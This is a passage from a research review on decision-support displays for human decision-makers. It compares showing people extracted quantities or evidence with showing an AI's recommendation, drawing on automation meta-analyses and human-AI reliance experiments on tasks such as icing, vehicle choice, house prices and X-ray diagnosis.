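In another experiment, people judged whether a film review was positive or negative from a few highlighted words. The system that chose the words had learned from a simulated reader, which gave each word a positive or negative value. People were right 76% of the time with these words, compared with 65% when the words came from LIME, a standard method for explaining a classifier's predictions. The classifier itself was right 78% of the time with the full reviews. LIME often chose words such as "movie", which had helped the classifier but mean little to a reader. Since LIME is meant to explain a model,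 the comparison mainly shows that words can explain a prediction well without summarizing the case well.

In the largest experiment, crowd workers decided whether to approve past loan applications, about half of which had ended in default. Everyone saw the five most informative facts about each application. Some also saw a predicted probability of repayment, and others saw a drawn face whose expression the system had learned to vary. After six rounds, people who saw the face were 94% as accurate as those who saw the probability. Accuracy fell when the researchers swapped faces between applications for which the stand-in network predicted the same decision, so the faces conveyed more than a verdict.

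The highlighted words loosely count as quantities-only support, because a reader can find them in the review. A face has no unit and no true value, so a loan officer couldn't check a slight frown against the application or cite it as a reason for refusing a loan. The method could instead learn which named quantities help people most, but every round would need new decisions, and doctors' time is expensive.

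### What a quantity adds to a person's decisions

Designers can estimate from past records whether a quantity is worth displaying. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, propose a measure for this (the first author is Ziyang Guo, not Yifan). It starts from the idea that any information people use will show up in their decisions. The value of a new signal *V* to someone who has already made decisions *D* is

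added value = *R*(*D* and *V*) − *R*(*D*)

where *R* is the average payoff of an ideal decision-maker who sees only what is in the brackets and uses it perfectly. To estimate it, an analyst trains one model to predict outcomes from past decisions alone and another to predict them from the decisions and the signal. The analyst then compares the payoffs of the best actions under each model.

Guo and colleagues illustrate their framework with the decision to carry an umbrella. Carrying it on a dry day means a loss of 50, getting wet means a loss of 100, and the other two outcomes involve no loss, so it is worth carrying when the chance of rain is above one third. Suppose it rains on 20% of the days when a woman leaves her umbrella at home, for an average loss of 20. Half of those days are cloudy, with a 40% chance of rain, and the other half are clear, with none. If she took the umbrella on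 the cloudy days, her average loss would be 30 on those days and zero on the clear ones, or 15 overall. Using the cloud signal would therefore reduce her average loss by 5 on the days when she now leaves the umbrella at home. If her decisions already reflected the look of the sky, the signal would add little.

The measure would rank extracted quantities that doctors overlook above those that merely predict well. In a crowdsourced experiment by Guo and colleagues, people improved more when an AI model provided more of this added information, and also when an explanation showed which features the information came from. However, participants saw the model's predictions, so the experiment didn't test quantities alone.

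The measure assumes that people use a quantity perfectly, but they may misread it or give it the wrong weight, as Amin and colleagues note about a similar measure. The added value is therefore an upper limit, and showing a quantity that scores well can still make decisions worse.

### Quantities that teach the reader

Noti, Donahue and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning*, model a doctor who gives some tests the wrong weight but learns from using them. The outcome is a weighted sum of independent test results. If *a* is a test's true weight and *h* is the doctor's, her average squared error is

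error = (sum of *a*² for tests not shown) + (sum of (*a* − *h*)² for tests shown)

A doctor who isn't shown a test loses the information it carries, but if she is shown it, her only loss comes from misjudging it. In one example, three tests have true weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, but the doctor believes they are 0.8, 0.2 and 0.15.

| Tests shown | Error |
|---|---|
| None | 0.14 |
| All three | 0.2525 |
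| Only the tests with true weights of 0.2 and 0.1 | 0.0925 |

Showing the decision-maker every test result is worse than showing her none, because she hugely overrates the most informative test. In general, showing her a test result helps when the weight she gives it is between zero and twice the correct weight. Noti and colleagues suggest that dashboards already reflect this. For example, many weather apps show humidity, which people know how to interpret, although the dew point is a better guide to how uncomfortable the air will feel.

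If the doctor never sees the best test, however, she never learns how much weight to give it. Suppose that she learns a test's correct weight after using it once. With all three tests, her error is 0.2525 for the first patient and zero from then on. With only the two safer tests, it is 0.0925 for the first patient and 0.09 for every later one. After three patients, showing all three tests gives the lower total error. A designer should therefore choose tests the doctor already understands if the next few patients matter most, and more informative tests if there is time for her to learn their weights. Noti and colleagues prove that when the tests are independent, the best plan is to pick one set and keep showing it.

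Medical tests are usually correlated, and Guan, Raman and Fang (2026) prove in *Human Decision-Making with AI Assistance under Correlated Features* that always showing the same set can then do arbitrarily badly. A doctor who always sees chest X-rays and blood cultures for suspected pneumonia has to guess each patient's oxygen level from them, but never learns how much oxygen matters. The best plan is to vary the tests at first and then settle on one set.

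Even a weak correlation can justify variety. Suppose two tests are equally important, the display has room for only one, and each use of a test halves the doctor's error about its weight. If the designer counts each patient as 99% as important as the one before, then under Guan and colleagues' formula, alternating the tests is better once the correlation between them exceeds about 0.12. Finding the best plan in general is again NP-hard, and Guan and colleagues tested their methods only on artificial data.

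In both models, the doctor's weights move closer to the correct values each time she uses a test, which in practice requires her to learn what happened to her patients. The pathologists in Einhorn's study of Hodgkin's disease seldom learned this, so varying what they saw might have confused them without teaching them anything.

### Steering by selection

A list of true facts can steer a person as strongly as a recommendation. Suppose a bail file contains ten independent facts about whether a defendant will miss his court date. Five double the odds and the other five halve them. A judge who starts at even odds and reads the whole file stays at 50%. If the display shows only three facts, a judge who takes them at face value arrives at 89% (odds of 8 to 1) when all three count against him, and at 11% when all three are in his favour.

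If the system had recommended detention, the judge could have seen that and disagreed. After reading three accurate facts, she is likely to feel that she reached the conclusion alone, although whoever wrote the selection rule strongly influenced it. Checking the facts against their sources won't reveal this influence, because all of them are correct. A sophisticated judge would discount three damning facts if she knew that the display always picks the worst, but she can know this only if somebody discloses the rule.

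The experiments by Hilgard and colleagues suggest that people may not notice such influence. Before training, the faces were arbitrary, and people who saw them judged loans less accurately than people without advice. As the faces improved over six rounds, accuracy rose from 51% to 65% even among participants who said they relied only or mainly on the data. Some of them may have followed the faces without realising it, but the researchers say that participants may also have misreported their method, or that by the end only those who were good at using the data may still have relied on it.

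Guo and Spiess acknowledge that a designer with different aims could deceive people by leaving out the most relevant features. They still consider highlighting attractive for parties who don't fully trust each other, because the designer can't falsify the values. A display can't, for example, show an arrest that never happened. But the designer can still influence the reader considerably by choosing which true values to show. In their simulation, ten true features moved the reader closer to a price the algorithm already knew than all 43 did. An algorithm could select features in the same way to move a judge toward a predicted risk, which would convey the score without displaying it.

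An algorithm that hides the most informative test because the doctor would misread it is also steering her, even if the aim is to help. Noti and colleagues find no formal difference between simplifying the doctor's problem in this way and manipulating her, and suggest that people judge such cases by what is at stake. Introducing a doctor to a new blood test seems reasonable, but leading her to order a costly or invasive test that is less informative than the alternatives does not. A fixed list makes it harder to steer the decision in a particular case, because nobody can adapt it to one defendant. But its author can still leave out a whole category of facts, such as everything that counts in a defendant's favour.

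## What did automation research find about stopping before the recommendation?

Researchers in aviation and defence were comparing status displays with command displays long before machine learning could read a scan or a case file. A status display describes the situation and leaves the response to the operator, whereas a command display recommends the response. In the four-stage model of Parasuraman and colleagues, a status display stops after information analysis and a command display continues to decision selection.

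A status such as "hostile aircraft" sums up the case in one label, much as a score does in one number. Most of these experiments therefore test the effect of leaving out the recommendation, and are weaker evidence about replacing a score with separate quantities.

### Experiments with correct and incorrect aids

In an air-defence simulation by Crocoll and Coury (1990), participants identified aircraft and decided whether to engage them. An automated aid gave some participants its identification of each aircraft, some its recommendation, and some both. The three groups did about equally well when the aid was right. When it was wrong, performance fell least in the group that had received only the identification.

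Ice on an aircraft is a harder test, because pilots have little time and few ways to check what they see on a display. Bragg, Basar and colleagues (2002), in *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety*, report a survey of 386 regional-airline pilots, 93% of whom relied mainly on sight to detect ice. Pilots cannot see every surface from the cockpit and may miss ice on the tail. The team was designing a system in which a neural network estimates icing severity from measurements such as airspeed, the wing's angle to the airflow and the forces on the control surfaces. This estimate is an early example of an extracted quantity.

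A member of that team tested the two kinds of display on 27 pilots (Sarter and Schroeder, 2001, *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*). Nine pilots had a status display, nine had a command display and nine had no aid. Each flew 20 simulated approaches with icing. Both displays helped pilots handle the ice when the information was accurate, but when it was inaccurate, pilots with an aid did worse than pilots without one. The drop in performance was especially large with the command display, and also when the type of icing was unfamiliar.

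The status display was safer than the command display but still risky, because a pilot who believes a wrong diagnosis will choose the wrong response even without a recommendation. When a diagnosis leaves only one sensible response, showing the diagnosis is nearly the same as recommending that response.

Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman (2007) used a military command task in which participants matched friendly units with enemy targets. One aid organised the relevant information, and three others recommended matches in different ways. The aids were right in either 60% or 80% of cases. Correct support made decisions faster. Wrong support reduced accuracy more with the three recommending aids than with the informing one, but this difference appeared in the 80% condition, probably because people who had learned to expect good advice had stopped checking it.

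### The trade between routine cases and failures

These results describe a trade. Suppose that a command display adds *g* percentage points of accuracy over a status display when the aid is right, and costs *l* points when it is wrong. If the aid is wrong in a share *q* of cases, the command display gives more correct decisions overall when

(1 − *q*) × *g* > *q* × *l*

or, rearranged, when *q* is less than *g* / (*g* + *l*). With an invented gain of 5 points and a loss of 30, the break-even point is 5/35, or about 14%. A command display would be the better choice for an aid that is wrong in 5% of cases and the worse choice for one that is wrong in 20%. If each extra mistake does twice as much harm as each extra success does good, the break-even point falls to about 8%.

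A designer needs to know *g*, *l* and *q* to use this rule, but the experiments give these values only for the tasks tested. Researchers have therefore looked for a general pattern.

### The meta-analysis of 18 experiments

Onnasch, Wickens, Li and Manzey (2014) pooled 18 experiments that compared at least two degrees of automation. An aid has a higher degree if it does more of the work within a stage or also takes on later stages. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) simplify this to two degrees. A lower-degree aid only diagnoses the situation, and a higher-degree aid also advises what to do.

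Few of the original papers reported effect sizes, so Onnasch and colleagues ranked the conditions of each experiment by degree of automation and again by performance, treating conditions as tied if they did not differ significantly. They then calculated Kendall's tau, a correlation between two rankings that runs from −1 to 1, and averaged it across experiments.

| Measure | Experiments | Average correlation with degree of automation |
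|---|---|---|
| Performance while the automation works | 16 | 0.51 |
| Performance by hand after it breaks down | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload reported by the operator | 12 | −0.24 |
| Awareness of the situation | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation was associated with better performance in routine conditions and worse performance when the automation failed. Onnasch and colleagues call this the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall farther.

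Onnasch and colleagues looked separately at the six experiments that compared aids that only analyze information with aids that also select an action. In that group, the correlation for routine performance rose to 0.68 and the correlation for performance after a breakdown fell to −0.90. They concluded that the harm is most likely to begin when a system starts choosing actions. They attribute this to people staying aware of the situation when they choose an action themselves, just as people remember words better when they have produced them. They advise keeping operators involved in choosing actions wherever having to return to manual control is a serious concern.

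The figure of −0.90 is weakly supported because only two of the six experiments measured performance after a breakdown. Their correlations were −0.82 and −1.00, and Onnasch and Manzey co-authored both. The analysis's conclusion about where the harm begins therefore depends on one research group's work.

For the second row of the table, Onnasch and colleagues counted only cases in which the automation stopped completely, not cases in which it gave wrong advice. People then had to do its task by hand, as hospital staff would if their software went offline. Onnasch and colleagues classed following bad advice as poor awareness of the situation, and none of the three experiments with incorrect aids contributed to either of those rows. The 2014 averages and the three experiments are separate evidence for caution about recommendations, and the experiments bear more directly on over-reliance.

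Ranks also hide what produced a correlation. Suppose an experiment has one condition without an aid and three with different aids, and that the three aids are equally useful. Of the six possible pairs of conditions, three show an improvement and three are ties. With the usual correction for ties, tau is

3 / √(6 × 3) = 0.71

Onnasch and colleagues list a high correlation, 0.71, for the routine results of Crocoll and Coury, even though groups in that study did about equally well with the identification and the recommendation. Part of the 0.51 may therefore reflect the benefit of having any aid at all.

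Ranks also leave out the size of a difference. An experiment with two conditions can score only −1, 0 or 1, so a significant difference of 2 percentage points counts as much as one of 40. Neither *g* nor *l* can be recovered from the averages.

### The dispute over complex workplaces

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that the meta-analysis tells designers little about cockpits and control rooms. Fourteen of its 18 experiments used students as participants. Jamieson and Skraaning combined the other four with their own experiment, which used licensed operators in a full nuclear power plant simulator, and found hardly any pattern.

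| Participants | Routine performance | After a breakdown | Awareness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military personnel outside their own field, routing drones | −0.82 | Not measured | 0 |
| Active-duty military personnel, future drone missions | 0 | Not measured | 0 |
| Air traffic controllers | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Airline pilots with icing displays | 1 | Not measured | Not measured |
| Nuclear operators | 0 | Not measured | 1 |

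The routine correlations average about 0.04, compared with 0.51 in the full set. Contrary to the prediction, the nuclear operators' situation awareness improved as their procedures became more automated.

Jamieson and Skraaning suspect that the concept of levels is itself flawed and that more data would not fix it. Real systems combine many automatic devices that people switch on and off independently, so nobody can place the whole system on one scale. They cite a report from the American aviation regulator on airlines that had written strict levels of automation into their policies. Several of these airlines later dropped the levels and let pilots choose whatever combination of functions suited the situation.

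The objection weakens any general law about degrees of automation more than it weakens the narrower comparison of status and command displays. Professional pilots flew the icing approaches, and their performance fell more when a command display was wrong than when a status display was. The table omits this result because the pilots never had to take over from an aid that had stopped.

The zeros are also ambiguous. Expert participants are scarce, and a small experiment can easily miss a real difference, which the ranking method then records as a tie. Five experiments with mostly zeros therefore can't show that the degree of automation makes no difference to experts. Researchers have measured little so far, since only one of the five experiments tested performance after a breakdown.

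### Students choosing uncrewed vehicles

Researchers had often added information to a recommendation to make it easier to understand, a practice known as transparency. Pharmer and colleagues describe a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which transparency improved accuracy by a large amount and speed by a medium amount, and also made people depend more on the automation. These gains came from adding information to a recommendation, so they don't show whether the information would be enough on its own.

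Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues (2025) set out to separate the two in *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, and to their knowledge were the first to do so. They asked 142 students to choose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. A map showed how long each vehicle would take to arrive, how easily others could discover it and how much fuel it would use, with lower numbers being better. Each mission gave the three qualities different weights, and obstacles such as traffic on a vehicle's path changed its numbers.

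One group of students had only the map. A second group also saw a display of the weights and a bar for each quality of each vehicle, adjusted by the system for the obstacles. A third group saw the same bars, along with each quality's original value and the amount that each obstacle had added or subtracted. Every student completed 60 missions with a recommended vehicle and 60 without.

The bars without a recommendation are quantities-only support, since the students had to combine the three values themselves.

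The aid recommended the right vehicle in 82.5% of missions. Its mistakes came from missing an obstacle or miscalculating its effect, so the bars were wrong whenever the recommendation was. Suppose arrival time has a weight of 80%, vehicle 1 takes 12 minutes and vehicle 2 takes 18, but traffic adds 10 minutes to vehicle 1's journey. Vehicle 2 is the right choice because it arrives in 18 minutes, while vehicle 1 takes 22. A system that overlooks the traffic draws a 12-minute bar for vehicle 1 and recommends it. Hiding the recommendation leaves the misleading bar in place, so a student can avoid the mistake only by noticing the traffic on the map.

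Students chose the right vehicle in 89% of missions with a recommendation and 85% without. They were also a little faster with a recommendation, taking 16.1 seconds per correct decision compared with 17.4. Their workload and trust in the system did not differ significantly. A student who followed every recommendation would have scored 82.5%, so the students corrected some of the aid's mistakes.

The accuracy for each combination of displays is more informative. The values for students who had only the map are approximate because they are calculated from the published averages.

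| | Without a recommendation | With a recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Map only | About 84% | About 86% |
| Map and added information | 86% | 91% |

Accuracy was about the same with quantities alone as with a recommendation alone, and highest with both. The added information improved accuracy significantly only when there was a recommendation.

Gegoff and colleagues had predicted the reverse, expecting people without a recommendation to study the information more closely and so gain more from it. Students did judge the information's accuracy slightly better without a recommendation, at 94% correct compared with 93%. The difference was statistically significant, but over 60 missions it amounts to less than one extra correct judgement.

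The table suggests that quantities added about 5 points with a recommendation and 2 points without one, but the two gains did not differ significantly. If the true gains were equal, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 28% of the time. The experiment therefore doesn't support the prediction that quantities work better alone, and it doesn't establish that they work better, or only, with a recommendation.

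Students reached a correct decision faster with the most detailed display, which showed how the system had arrived at each bar, than with the bars alone (15.7 versus 19.9 seconds). They also reported a lower workload and more trust. Gegoff and colleagues credit the simple symbols that marked each obstacle. However, the extra detail did not significantly improve the students' ability to recognise inaccurate information.

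### Why the results differ

Participants in the older experiments did better with the status display when the aid was wrong, while Gegoff and colleagues' students did better overall with a recommendation. These results are compatible because the 89% is an average over missions with good and bad advice. If recommendations had lowered the students' scores by 20 points on the 17.5% of missions where the aid was wrong, an improvement of 9 points on the rest would still have produced the overall gain of 4.

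The students could also check the aid far more easily than the pilots could. They had up to a minute for each mission and a map with all the information they needed, whereas a pilot who suspects the icing display may have nothing better to consult. After each mission, the students learned whether they had chosen correctly and whether the recommendation had been right.

The vehicle task also suits a recommendation because it has a right answer and fixed weights, so the aid could do the adding up, which formulas do better than people. The students could notice on the map what the system had missed, but they had no other private information that might have given the quantities an advantage.

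People can also rely too little on recommendations. Pharmer and colleagues report an earlier experiment on steering a ship away from a collision, in which the aid was right 87% of the time but students followed it only 71% of the time. Ships passed each other at more than twice the distance when the students followed the advice. In a new experiment, the researchers told students what the aid took into account, and the students followed it more and steered more safely. Removing a recommendation prevents people from following it when it is wrong, but it also removes help that many of them were already using too little.

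Some of the disagreement remains unexplained. Onnasch and colleagues argue that people stay alert when they choose an action themselves. If so, the nuclear operators should have become less aware of the situation as automation increased, but they became more aware. The students without a recommendation should also have inspected the information much more closely, but the difference was one percentage point.

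The design of the vehicle experiment may have narrowed that difference. After every mission, students with the added information had to report whether it was accurate, and then learned whether they were right. This gave them a reason to inspect the bars even when they had a recommendation. Few workplaces ask for such a judgement on every case, so a recommendation might reduce checking more at work than it did in the laboratory. Gegoff and colleagues suggest measuring how much people examine the information by tracking their eye movements instead of asking them about it.

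## Do people working with AI decide better from evidence than from a recommendation?

The experiment with uncrewed vehicles is one of a growing number that hide a machine's recommendation and show only the evidence. Computer scientists have run most of the others, usually with machine-learning models and members of the public recruited online. The evidence they show participants ranges from highlighted words to similar past cases, so few of their displays strictly count as quantities-only support.

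### Hotel reviews and meals

An early result strongly favoured the recommendation. Lai and Tan (2018), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked crowd workers to tell genuine hotel reviews from fake ones written by paid writers. A model that added up a weight for each word was right 87% of the time. Eighty people tried each display, and each judged 20 reviews after seeing three examples.

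| What people saw | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| The review only | 51.1% |
| The review with its ten most important words highlighted | Slightly higher |
| The model's verdict | 61.9% |
| The verdict and two similar reviews | 69.7% |
| The verdict and highlighted words | 72.5% |
| The verdict and a statement that the model is right 87% of the time | 74.6% |

Without help, people were about as accurate as chance. Seeing only the model's verdict raised their accuracy by 11 points, to 62%. Someone who copied the model on 30% of the reviews and guessed the rest would have scored about the same. Copying it on 65% would have raised the score to about 74%, and copying it on every review would have produced the best score.

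The highlighting gave participants little information. It marked which words mattered but not whether they pointed to a genuine review or a fake, since that would have revealed the algorithm's verdict. One participant had noticed that the fake review among the examples used "my" and "I" a lot, and looked for those words. Lai and Tan suspect that highlighting might not have helped at all without the examples.

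Lai and Tan's experiment also showed how easily people can be led to rely on a verdict without good reason. People followed the verdict more often when the researchers highlighted words at random, and when a statement gave the model's accuracy as only 50%. They followed correct verdicts somewhat more often than wrong ones, but the difference was statistically significant in only two of the five displays the researchers checked. If the model had been worse, following it as readily would have lowered people's accuracy.

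*Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) used evidence that was much easier to interpret. Volunteers and crowd workers chose which of two meals contained more of a nutrient such as fat or fibre. Each nutritional fact came up in three questions: one before any help, one with help and one that tested whether people had learned the fact. The researchers measured gain as the share of the possible improvement that people achieved. Going from 60% to 80% correct is a gain of 0.5, because it is half of the possible 40 points.

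When a simulated assistant gave both a recommendation and an explanation, people's gain was 0.34, compared with 0.17 on questions without help, but on the later test they did no better than without help. Having them answer before they saw the advice did not help them learn either. In another experiment, people saw only the explanation, for example that avocados are a significant source of fat. Their gain was 0.42, compared with 0.16 without help, and on the later test it was 0.34, compared with 0.14. A replication gave similar results.

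Gajos and Mamykina borrowed the idea from research on navigation. Dey and colleagues had found that people who saw their position on a map without turn arrows navigated as well as people who had the arrows, and learned more about the route. People who have to work out the answer themselves apparently process the information more deeply.

The experiments don't show that the explanation alone led to better decisions than the recommendation, because the two were tested on different people. Most of the people who got recommendations were volunteers, while most of those who saw only explanations were paid workers. The assistant was also always right, so nobody could over-rely on it. When only one of the meals contains avocado, the explanation practically identifies the answer.

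### Evidence for every option

Miller illustrates his proposal for withholding recommendations with two imaginary friends. Bluster always tells you what to do and then explains why. Prudence asks what you have in mind and gives you the evidence for and against it. When Miller surveyed the audience at a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster.

People may feel differently when they have work to finish. Miller also cites experiments by Buçinca and colleagues, in which designs that made people think before they accepted advice slightly reduced over-reliance but were the least popular. He recommends his approach, hypothesis-driven support, for decisions of some consequence that come up rarely and leave time to explore the options. That seems to exclude repetitive work, such as reading dozens of chest X-rays a day.

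Le and colleagues tested the approach in an experiment with 302 people and 12 houses. Participants judged from each house's features how likely its price was to be low, medium or high. One group also saw the model's prediction and the weight of each feature for or against it. A second group saw the same weights but not the prediction they referred to. A third saw the weights for all three price ranges and no prediction. The researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong on half of them.

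| | Prediction and its evidence | Evidence for the hidden prediction | Evidence for all three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong (over-reliance) | 73.9% | 54.2% | 53.3% |
| Disagreed when it was right (under-reliance) | 17.8% | 41.3% | 24.4% |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.290 | 0.295 | 0.267 |
| Time | 17.9 minutes | 18.6 minutes | 18.1 minutes |

The Brier score is the average squared difference between people's stated confidence in an answer and the result, counted as 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The third group did significantly better than the other two, but the task was hard for everyone. Someone who always stated 50% confidence would have scored 0.25, better than all three groups.

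The first two columns isolate the effect of hiding the prediction. Over-reliance fell by 20 points and under-reliance rose by 23, so people were no more accurate overall. They could see the weights but not which price the weights supported, and many ignored them. The improvement came in the third group, which saw no prediction but had more evidence. Le and colleagues did not test a display with both a prediction and the evidence for all three prices, so the improvement may have come entirely from the extra evidence.

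The result also depends on how often the model is wrong. The earlier rule for command and status displays applies here too. Compared with evidence for all three prices, the recommendation gained 6.6 points when the model was right and lost up to 20.6 when it was wrong. The break-even point is therefore

6.6 / (6.6 + 20.6) = 24%

If people behaved the same way with a better model, the recommendation would produce more correct decisions as long as the model was wrong in less than 24% of cases. The true break-even point is probably higher, because someone who rejects a wrong price range can still choose the other wrong one. If only half of the extra rejections led to the right answer, the loss would fall to 10.3 points and the break-even point would rise to 39%.

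Bad evidence misled people even when the prediction was hidden. In a second experiment, 95 people explained their choices in writing. For one house, all the evidence favoured a medium price, and there was strong evidence against a high one. Every participant who saw the evidence for all three prices chose medium, but the correct answer was high.

For another house, the evidence for low and medium was about equally strong. Participants noticed this and relied instead on the house's features or on what they considered most important. A single recommendation would not have shown how close the two options were.

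When the input is an image, the evidence can be named concepts instead of features such as a house's location. *Visual Evaluative AI* (Le, Miller and colleagues, 2024) describes a tool that finds such concepts in a magnified photograph of a skin lesion. The user selects a possible diagnosis and sees how strongly each concept counts for or against it. A dermatologist could check the concepts against the photograph, whereas a numerical weight for a house's location is harder to check.

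### How equal accuracy can hide different errors

Two displays can lead to the same number of mistakes but different kinds. Suppose two doctors examine the same 200 X-rays, of which 100 show a fracture.

| | Cautious doctor | Ready doctor |
|---|---|---|
| Fractures reported, out of 100 | 70 | 90 |
| Healthy bones reported as fractured, out of 100 | 10 | 30 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 80% |
| Sensitivity, *d′* | 1.8 | 1.8 |
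| Criterion, *c* | 0.38 | −0.38 |

Signal detection theory describes this difference with two measures. In this theory, sensitivity is a person's ability to tell the two kinds of case apart, which differs from the sensitivity of a medical test. The criterion is the amount of evidence she requires before she says yes. If *H* is the share of fractures that she reports and *F* the share of healthy bones that she reports as fractured, then

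*d′* = *Z*(*H*) − *Z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [*Z*(*H*) + *Z*(*F*)]

*Z* turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. For the cautious doctor, *Z*(0.70) is 0.52 and *Z*(0.10) is −1.28, which gives the values in the table. A positive *c* means a doctor needs strong evidence to report a fracture, and a negative *c* means she reports one readily.

The doctors are equally good at recognising fractures, but one misses 30 and the other, who is readier to report a fracture, misses 10. The readier doctor may be better in an emergency department, because a second scan can correct a false alarm. If the task were to match suspects to evidence from a crime, the same readiness would lead to 30 false accusations instead of 10.

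In *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, Benk and Miller (2026) used these measures to compare recommendations with evidence. Their 290 participants judged whether a certain theme was present in sets of 16 words that included some meant to mislead them. Each person completed ten puzzles with feedback and then ten without. The AI's answers came from GPT-4 and were set by the researchers to be 70% accurate.

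One group had no help, and another received only a yes-or-no recommendation. A third received a recommendation with an explanation, and a fourth received one with a tool for exploring alternatives. The last group could explore the evidence and its uncertainty but saw no recommendation.

Accuracy and sensitivity did not differ significantly between the five groups, so none of the aids clearly improved on having no help. The criterion did differ. Compared with people who had no help, it was 0.19 lower with a plain recommendation, 0.34 lower with an explanation and 0.21 lower with the exploration tool. With evidence alone it was 0.09 lower, which could easily have been chance. People who received a recommendation, with or without an explanation, also lowered their criterion between the first ten puzzles and the last ten.

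Benk and Miller conclude that recommendations introduce a hidden bias, which evidence alone avoids. The contrast is convincing for recommendations with explanations but less so for plain ones, where the criterion was only 0.10 lower than with evidence alone. If the groups were of similar size, a difference that large would arise by chance about one time in ten.

A lower criterion can also make people more accurate. The baseline criterion in this experiment was 1.16, which means that people said no far too often if half of the puzzles had themes. Suppose that a person's *d′* is 1.8, as in the fracture example. At a criterion of 1.16, she would find the theme in 40 of 100 puzzles that had one and report a theme in 2 of 100 that didn't. If her criterion fell by 0.34, those numbers would rise to 53 and 4.

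Benk and Miller found no such improvement. Sensitivity may have fallen slightly with the recommendation, or 20 puzzles per person may have been too few to detect a small gain. The experiment shows that a recommendation can change how much evidence people require without visibly changing their accuracy. An organisation that cares more about one kind of error should therefore count false alarms and misses separately.

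### Similar cases without a diagnosis

Doctors have long compared difficult cases with earlier ones, and software can find such cases in an archive. In *Never tell me the odds*, Cabitza, Natali and colleagues (2024) tested this with 16 orthopaedists and 18 X-rays of the spine. Each doctor first decided whether the X-ray showed a fracture. The system then showed the two most similar cases that had the same diagnosis as the doctor's, and the most similar case with the opposite diagnosis. It did not classify the new X-ray or give a probability.

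Accuracy over the 288 diagnoses rose from 78.8% to 80.9%, which was not statistically significant. The doctors changed their minds only 16 times, correcting 11 wrong answers and replacing 5 right answers with wrong ones. If the similar cases had no effect, and each change was equally likely to be right or wrong, a split at least this uneven would occur about one time in five.

The doctors' error pattern hardly changed. They recognised 90% of the fractures before seeing the similar cases and 91% afterwards, and they cleared 67% and then 71% of the healthy spines. The criterion calculated from these rates was −0.42 before and −0.40 after, so the doctors reported fractures readily both times. Cabitza and colleagues didn't test a recommendation, so the same doctors might have gained more from one, or become more likely to follow a wrong one. The study also had no group that looked at each X-ray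 twice without seeing similar cases, so even the small gain may partly reflect a second look.

*Content-based image retrieval assists radiologists in diagnosing eye and orbital mass lesions in MRI* (2025) reports a larger gain. Radiologists made the correct diagnosis in 55.9% of cases with their usual reference tools and in 70.6% with only a tool that retrieved similar images. With both, they reached 83.3%, but this figure comes from 30 diagnoses. The retrieval tool helped most on easy cases, where accuracy rose from 66% to 91%. Accuracy on hard cases rose from 57% to 62%, which could be chance.

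Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2025), in *From Oracular to Judicial*, found more benefit on hard cases. They showed 16 spine surgeons and radiologists two maps of each X-ray, one marking the areas that supported a fracture and the other marking the areas that supported the opposite diagnosis. Experienced doctors became more accurate on complex cases, while less experienced doctors benefited less. The experienced doctors' improvement was barely statistically significant (*p* = 0.045), and they were a subgroup of a small sample.

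These displays give a doctor something to compare with the X-ray, but not a named quantity that she could measure again, such as the height a vertebra has lost. An algorithm also selects which past cases count as similar.

### Evidence next to a verdict

People may check a recommendation against its evidence if the evidence is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) asked 208 people to check claims, such as the claim that a windmill never produces as much energy as it takes to build. For each of eight claims, a language model gave a verdict and a percentage for its certainty. Participants could click to read the two documents behind the verdict, and had up to five minutes to decide whether to use the verdict or do more research.

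One group also saw an explanation of the verdict, another saw an explanation of the model's uncertainty, and the third saw no explanation. The model was right about half of the claims.

| | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained | No explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used a wrong verdict (over-reliance) | 39.5% | 32.1% | 35.5% |
| Did not use a correct verdict (under-reliance) | 23.9% | 28.6% | 27.2% |
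| Share of people who opened every document | 57% | 55% | 83% |

The differences in reliance between the three groups were not statistically significant. Across all three, participants used a correct verdict or declined a wrong one about 69% of the time. They named the documents as a basis for their decision more often than anything else on the screen. In earlier studies that Warren and colleagues cite, only 10% to 28% of people clicked on links to outside sources. In this study, the documents opened in the same window, and all but three of the 208 participants opened at least one.

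Far fewer people opened every document when they had an explanation, so explanations seem to have replaced some of the reading. Over-reliance did not noticeably increase, perhaps because most people still read at least part of the evidence. People who trusted the system more tended to use the documents less.

In Warren and colleagues' first trial sessions, participants had unlimited time to decide whether a claim was true, and they often read the documents and ignored the model. To keep participants interested in the AI, the researchers added the time limit and changed the question to whether to use the model's verdict. Every group in the final experiment saw that verdict, so the experiment can't show how people would have done with the documents alone.

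People with access to evidence don't always judge it well. In one study, researchers removed the names of the sources, and some participants treated statistics as a sign that a source was respectable. A display of extracted quantities could gain unearned credibility in the same way, because it consists largely of numbers.

### When evidence alone is enough

The experiments comparing a recommendation with evidence alone can be ordered by how often the aid was right. The uncrewed-vehicle experiment by Gegoff and colleagues also fits in this list.

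| Experiment | Aid right | Result with evidence alone |
|---|---|---|
| Lai and Tan, hotel reviews | 87% | Much less accurate than with a verdict |
| Gegoff and colleagues, uncrewed vehicles | 82.5% | 86% accurate, compared with 91% when a recommendation accompanied the same information |
| Benk and Miller, word puzzles | 70% | No significant difference |
| Le and colleagues, house prices | 50% | Better with evidence for every option, no different with evidence for one |

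Recommendations did best where the aid was most accurate, as the break-even rule predicts. The four experiments can't establish this pattern, because they also differ in task, participants and kind of evidence. But the pattern makes it risky to apply the house-price result to a model that is right 95% of the time.

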